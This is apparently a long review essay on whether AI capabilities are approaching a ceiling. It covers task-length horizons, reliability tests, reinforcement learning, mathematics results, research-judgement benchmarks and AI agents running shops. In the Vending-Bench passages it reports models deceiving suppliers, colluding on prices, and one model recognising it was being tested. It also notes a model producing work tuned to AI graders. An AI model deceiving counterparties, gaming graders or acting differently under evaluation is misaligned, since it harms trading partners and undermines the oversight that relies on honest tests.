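A model that builds on its own mistakes will do worse on long tasks than the assumption of independent errors predicts, while one that repairs them will do better. Suppose an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions and sees their results, makes an error on 1 percent of steps but notices and fixes nine errors in ten. Only 0.1 percent of steps then leave lasting damage, and the agent has an even chance of getting through 693 steps without any, instead of 69. Programming suits this kind of repair because a failed test reveals the error, but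 other mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account, may be impossible to reverse.

Developers can also add error correction outside the model. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), had a small model work through a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The system made no mistakes. If each answer is right 99 percent of the time, and a move must lead by four votes to win, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 96 million steps. This works only if the errors are independent, because voting can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

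### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores the results. For each agent, METR fits the curve

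ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are constants that METR estimates from the results. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The same agent's 80 percent horizon is only about 26 minutes.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a constant risk of error per minute, it would have had mixed results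 on nearly all of these tasks, so gaps in particular abilities matter as well as compounding errors.

GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leader at the start of 2026, and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. In January 2026 Cotra had predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months she thought that was much too low. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but recent growth has been faster.

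By then the test's tasks were becoming too short to measure the agents well. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

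At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year. A horizon of one 40-hour week would become ten weeks after the first year and about two years of work after the second. Extending the trend that far is open to several criticisms.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For these systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so equal steps on a time-horizon chart do not always represent equal gains in ability. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

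The human times are also uncertain. METR had no valid measurement for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. Among the 31 longest tasks, it had measured times for only 5. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. METR times only the people who succeed, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The true doubling time could be different if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

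Test tasks are also tidier than most work, which is a more serious difficulty. They come with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, and people who attempt them have no prior knowledge of the project. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. The Remote Labor Index is one attempt to test paid work directly, using freelance projects.

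Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have published on AI in their own research. Extrapolating the trend from other benchmark scores gives an 80 percent horizon of about 27 hours for the best model in September 2026. The companies' data imply roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of the difference arises because neither company measured the best model overall. When Naam compares horizons for the same models, the extrapolated ones are still 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's.

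The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The longer figures are extrapolations, not METR measurements, and some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. The comparison is still good evidence that a benchmark horizon greatly overstates the length of the tasks an agent can handle in ordinary research. But it does little to support the idea of a ceiling, because OpenAI's internal horizon also rose between June and October, though more slowly than the forecasts implied.

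Researchers also cannot tell from the trend where a plateau might lie, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. METR notes that at that stage, small changes in the data would hugely shift the estimated plateau. METR has found no sign of slowing so far.

### Reliability on easy questions

A model can have a high average score and still fail in ways that would ruin a long task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four. Questions in the same family require the same skill but differ in names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times without tools.

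The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 percent on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92 percent.

The five models would have done worse if their errors had been independent, since they averaged about 97 percent on one try and 0.97¹⁶ is only 61 percent. They did better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and repetition and voting cannot remove those errors.

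The result does not show that people are more reliable. Four people answered one question from each family, and nobody asked them to answer sixteen times. Individually they were right 91 percent of the time, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four could solve. The failure rates also don't apply to everyday requests, because the test included only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

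People made the most mistakes on logic and arithmetic and the fewest on pictures, and the order was reversed for models. Visual errors, mostly misjudged positions or miscounted objects, made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. Extra reasoning did little to prevent them. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the strict score on mathematical and symbolic questions from 55 to 98 percent, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones. An agent that has to read a screen or guide a robot could fail because of visual errors even with a perfect plan.

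### Failures that have lasted

A ceiling should show up as a task on which scores stop rising while other abilities improve. Disguising a planning problem still lowers scores after several generations of models, but by much less than it once did. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names in planning problems with random ones, GPT-4.1 failed all 20 of the problems it had solved before, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6 percent fewer.

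The Sokoban results look more like a plateau. In this puzzle a player pushes boxes through a maze, and one push into a corner can make the goal unreachable. GPT-5 solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, Gemini 3 Pro solved 14 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15, although Gemini's total across all eight problem types rose between the two versions. Scorpion Maidu solved 22 of the same problems, so the models' results can't be explained by the fact that Sokoban's worst cases are as hard as those of planning in general. The scores suggest at most a ceiling on one method, and the three models came out within about a year of one another.

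Visual errors have a longer history and are also becoming rarer. On the visual part of *Humanity's First Exam*, the strict score rose from 74 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 90 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 31 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62 percent for Fable 5.2. Almost all models still fail a few questions. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while few failed the other three.

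The lack of progress is clearer on tasks that depend on judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. No program can check such designs, so developers have less to train on. But a score of zero in a single round is weak evidence about later models, since models after GPT-3.5 improved on its score of zero on the planning problems.

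## Experiments on finding and judging explanations

Designing a useful test requires judging what its results would reveal. A common argument holds that language models can never make such judgements better than people do, because they learn about them mostly from human text. Developers first train a model to predict the next token of that text. A perfect predictor would write just as its sources do, mistakes included, so human ability would be a ceiling on the method.

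This argument underestimates how hard prediction can be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), gives the example of a scientific paper's results section. The researchers only had to write down what their experiment produced, but to predict those numbers reliably, a model would have to infer how the experiment would turn out. This shows that training on human text rewards abilities beyond those of the writers, though not that models acquire them. There is better evidence that models can surpass their human teachers in two other ways, by averaging out the teachers' errors and by training against a checker.

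### Averaging and checking

If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60 percent chance of being right and with independent errors, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. A model trained on their answers learns roughly how common each answer is, so it will do better than any of them if it always gives the most common one.

In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues found this effect in chess. They trained a model only on games between players rated 1,000 or lower, and it played at about 1,500 when it nearly always chose the move it gave the highest probability. A player with a 500-point advantage takes about 95 percent of the points. But a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay those players, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the games. Averaging, like voting among a model's repeated answers, cannot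 remove errors that most of the sources share.

Training against a checker avoids this problem, because the correct answer no longer depends on what people believe. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues trained the program AlphaGo Zero entirely on games against itself, with the result of each game as the only feedback. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A network of the same design trained on expert games predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse.

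Language models learn from automatic checks in a similar way. A program can compare an answer with a known solution, run a piece of code or verify a proof, and training then makes successful attempts more likely. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could also make up for a shortage of human text with data they generate by acting in simulations and the real world.

### What reinforcement learning adds

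Training by trial and reward is called reinforcement learning. In a widely used version, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each gets a reward r of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then gives each solution the score

A = (r − m) / s

where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

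If all eight attempts are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning may therefore only make a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so a high k reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

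Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt than the base models they were trained from, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the score at 256 attempts.

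A simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem X on 20 percent of attempts and problem Y on 1 percent. Training raises X to 90 percent and lowers Y to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 10.5 to 45 percent, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96 to 50 percent.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one set of school mathematics, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did enable a model to solve new problems. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would do the same.

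Later studies found conditions in which it does. Mingjie Liu and colleagues, in *ProRL* (2025), trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it then solved some kinds of puzzle on which the base model had failed at every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more than two, so a new combination of old skills can be a new ability.

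Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed the zero scores. They identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they gave the model a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems. Across five small models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method needs a stronger teacher, and only people could fill that role for the most capable model.

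The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found therefore applies to one way of training, and it need not be at human level. A base model's rare successes could include solutions that no person has found. If reinforcement learning only made those solutions common, it would still produce a system better than its human teachers.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean. People only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

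AI systems now outperform mathematicians at finding proofs for many problems that mathematicians have posed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. That score leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Solutions to open problems are stronger evidence, because the answers could not have been in the training data. Genewein and colleagues list a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a proof that solutions of a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time.

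In November 2026 AI also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the one that Häggström's colleague dismissed. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from the estimate of a simple formula, in 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a Lean proof obtained via Anthropic's Claude.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

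Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The analysis therefore does not support one possible explanation, that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which may take more searching than insight.

AI still fails on most open problems. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had tried about 4,000, most of them with only one prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent. No mathematician could do nearly as much in the same time, and failures after so little prompting don't reveal a ceiling.

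These results rule out a hard ceiling at human level for finding proofs. They are weaker evidence about explanation in general, because Lean can certify that a proof is correct, but not that it helps anyone understand why the theorem is true or that the theorem was worth proving. People also still largely chose the problems, a task Deutsch regards as central to intelligence.

### Unknown rules and hidden diagnoses

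In mathematics the rules are known in advance, but explaining the world usually requires guessing a rule from observations. ARC-AGI-3 tests a simple form of this with small games that have no instructions. A player has to act, watch what changes and work out both the rules and the goal. Players who need fewer actions score higher.

The test's creators expected people to remain more efficient than machines. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra has surpassed the human baseline. According to OpenAI, it used fewer actions than that baseline on 96 percent of levels. This is evidence against Larson's view that machines of the present kind cannot guess hypotheses, at least in games that respond immediately to every action. Wrong guesses about natural phenomena usually take longer to detect.

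Medical diagnosis is closer to ordinary explanation, since the evidence is incomplete and several diseases can produce the same symptoms. Microsoft published a study in *Science* in October 2026 that compared its AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist doctors. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before choosing a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) gives the results:

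| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors could consult reference materials on the very hard cases.

Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft described an earlier version of the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). Each case began with a short summary of the patient. A language model revealed further findings only when the doctor or AI system asked for them. Another model then compared the final answer with the published diagnosis. MAI-DxO had a single language model play a panel of doctors, one of whom listed possible diagnoses while another looked for evidence against the leading one. OpenAI's o3 scored 79 percent without the panel, though its tests cost more, so most of the accuracy came from the underlying model.

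This format is a fuller test of weighing explanations than a written exam, because the participant has to decide which evidence to collect. It leaves out the physical examination and the conversation with a frightened or forgetful patient. In the earlier version, the gatekeeper also made up plausible results for tests missing from the original report. Some of the journal's cases may have been in the models' training data, but Nori and colleagues found similar accuracy on recent cases that most of the models could not have seen.

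A claim that the system exceeds people depends most on which doctors it was compared with. The journal selects cases that are difficult even for specialists, and a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The study shows that the system outperforms generalists on these cases by a wide margin. To show that it outperforms the best human experts, Microsoft would have to give each case to specialists in the relevant disease or to a hospital team.

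### Choosing between research proposals

No one can look up which research project to pursue, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the opinions of experienced researchers. A Claude model wrote proposals for research on AI safety. The researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart, using only scores from researchers who said they were strongly confident.

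From each pair of proposals, a model has to pick the one the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with them 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77 percent of the time. Because there are so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

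Newer models have not done better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below it. This looks more like a plateau than most results on AI do, since the same models improved greatly at mathematics and programming. But the scores are uncertain enough that moderate progress could have gone undetected, and some results suggest that the models have ability the main score does not measure. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. When it could reason for longer, its score on the main test rose from 48 to 60 percent, according to the full *TASTE* paper.

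The human figure of 77 percent applies to cases chosen because people were sure of their views. Before the discussions and the filtering by confidence, researchers agreed with one another only about 53 percent of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculates that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubts that they or the models could form a considered opinion with so little time and material.

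A more basic problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. A machine with better judgement than the researchers would lose points wherever they were mistaken. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test also penalises originality, since an excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026 counts as a miss.

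### Designing experiments

Real outcomes are a better standard when researchers have the resources to obtain them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposed an experiment, a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, and the model interpreted the results and proposed the next experiment. Every participant used the same coding agent, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

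The experimenters recruited 24 human experts and used the best attempt on each problem as the standard. They measured how much computing a participant needed to reach a given result. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and a model took 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled every 14.6 months. Gains take longer to find late in a project, so a slightly better series of experiments can reach the expert's final score far sooner.

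Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the solutions against the published literature for new ideas. It found no new components. Most of the better solutions combined known methods. But the human experts' solutions contained no new components either, and 92 percent of them used only known recipes or combinations of known parts. The test therefore shows no human advantage in invention, perhaps because it is hard to invent something with only 40 hours on one chip.

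The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

In these problems, a model could see a score after every experiment, which researchers often cannot do. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a version of four of the problems that withheld the score and the method of calculating it. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never attempted the harder version, so nobody knows whether their efficiency would have fallen as much.

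### Open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions without giving them a score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to write its own paper on each. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers. The experimenters call this method a shadow evaluation.

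The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. They had also started from hypotheses similar to the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

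More money would probably not have helped, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways when it attempted one of the questions.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers, so they may have been harsher than usual. But both papers broke the conference's page limit, and the agents' automatic reviews never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and stronger models have appeared since.

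Those automatic reviews had already found many of the flaws that the human authors later criticised, such as hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues infer that models may be better at recognising poor research than at producing good research. If so, developers could use the reviews as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects every paper would have looked just as accurate.

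Tests of ordinary professional research find similar weaknesses in newer models. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

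Epoch's standard reflects one employer's expectations, and a model that falls short of it may still be useful. But the two leading models differ widely in this skill despite similar benchmark scores, so the skill is unlikely to have hit a common limit.

### A ceiling on judgement or a shortage of feedback

AI has done best where a checker exists and worst where people have to judge the whole result. One explanation is that current methods of building AI limit how good its judgement can become. Another is that developers have too few reliable signals for training that judgement. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" in reinforcement learning, which depends on tasks with clear right answers.

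A model's own opinion is a poor substitute for such answers. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, so training on those preferences could reinforce the errors. Training against another model is also risky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, observes that Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which is often not what the user wanted.

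Human judgement is also an unreliable signal. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. A model trained to agree with such reviewers would also learn the noise in their decisions.

Experiments with known outcomes can separate the two explanations. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They also reran 24 experiments nine times each to estimate the error that no forecaster could avoid. The best models' error is about halfway between that minimum and the error of a crude guess that repeats the last score. It has fallen fairly steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, with no plateau so far, though predicting a score is a narrower skill than recognising an important question.

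A more direct test would be to carry out both projects in several thousand pairs of research proposals and record which project in each pair produced the more useful result. Developers would train models to predict these outcomes in some fields and test them in others, alongside human experts who had seen the same training outcomes. If the models' accuracy rose to the experts' level or beyond, a shortage of feedback would have been the main obstacle. If it levelled off well below the experts' through several generations of models, despite plenty of outcomes to learn from, that would be good evidence of a ceiling on the method. The models might also improve only in the fields they had trained on, and so need new feedback for each one.

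That last result would matter because such feedback is slow and expensive. A game of Go ends within minutes, but the value of a research direction may take years to become clear. A scientist develops judgement from perhaps a few dozen projects, with help from colleagues and teachers. A method that needs thousands of completed projects in every field could remain worse than the best scientists for a long time, even if a machine that learns from fewer examples could in principle surpass them.

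## Evidence from AI systems that handle money and paid work

Since 2025, several groups have had AI agents run shops, manage budgets and take on freelance projects. These trials come closer than any written test to measuring how well AI can control resources. Running a business also tests judgement without a panel of reviewers, because the business's bank balance shows whether its decisions made money.

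### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was given some money to start with and told to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and answered customers on the office messaging system. Employees of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, restocked the shop and posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

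The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold for $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

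A competent shopkeeper would have avoided these mistakes. Anthropic blamed many of them on missing tools and on training that makes the model too eager to please, and expected both to improve.

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was telling Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, probably because it ran on the same model and had the same weaknesses.

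Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions in the same period, and customers had grown tired of demanding discounts, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from a better model. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* had not tired of it, and they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Claudius and its chief executive also nearly agreed to a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance, and a member of staff had to tell them that a 1958 US law forbids this.

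### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs also runs *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which every model has the same tools. A model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, moves stock and sets prices. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the average year-end bank balance over several runs. The table adds results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

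| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |

The record has risen by about $822 a month, roughly in a straight line. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy could make around $63,000 in the year, about four times what Astra earned. At the current rate, the record would take almost five years to reach $63,000.

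Newer models do not always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth despite being one of the strongest models on other tests. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the research paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its score may partly reflect how it behaves when it suspects a test, and could understate how well it would run a real vending machine.

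Other scores may be too high. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers by inventing price histories, GPT-6 Sol by keeping goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 by concealing duplicate shipments. In an earlier contest between vending machines, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 began to coordinate prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), although GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum it had proposed. Real suppliers could sue over such deception, and price-fixing is a crime in the United States, so a real business might not keep all of these profits.

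### Businesses with real money

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000 and a three-year lease. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also mishandled schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months. Five months after the opening, an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found no other customers in the shop and only $60,000 left.

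One of the founders, quoted in the Retail Owners Institute's *When an AI agent opens a new store*, suggested as an explanation that Luna could do each task separately, such as buying stock and setting reasonable prices, but might lack "a strategic element". New shops often lose money under human managers too, and Andon Labs did not open a similar human-run shop for comparison.

A more recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, gave agents greater freedom: three models each invented and ran five online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a web browser. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and had to deliver within 24 hours something a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money.

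| Model | Sales in five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have lost nothing and beaten all three, so the ranking is a poor measure of business skill. The advertising results are more useful. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with roughly 4 percent for a typical business run by people. That gap is uncertain too, because it rests on 11 sales and the agents had little time in 77 hours to learn from their first customers.

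### Freelance projects

An AI doing a paid project doesn't have to find customers, because a client has already said what to make. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, contains 240 such projects worth a combined $144,000. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional produced for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

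When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 scores of 4.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best result rose from 6 projects to 99 in about thirteen months. Some of that gain came from upgrades the Center for AI Safety made to the software around the models for its July tests.

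These figures show no plateau, and AI systems passed the 2.5 percent mark within months. But Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on nearly 59 percent of projects. Even a perfect score would show only that AI matches one paid professional per project, who need not be among the best in the field. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show that AI could do a freelancer's whole job, which also includes winning clients, working out what they want and handling changes of mind.

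### Ability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that greater skill would give machines control. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that what matters is power, defined as the ability to change one's environment. People today have far more power than people ten thousand years ago, though their brains are much the same, because they have better tools and can build on what others learned. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

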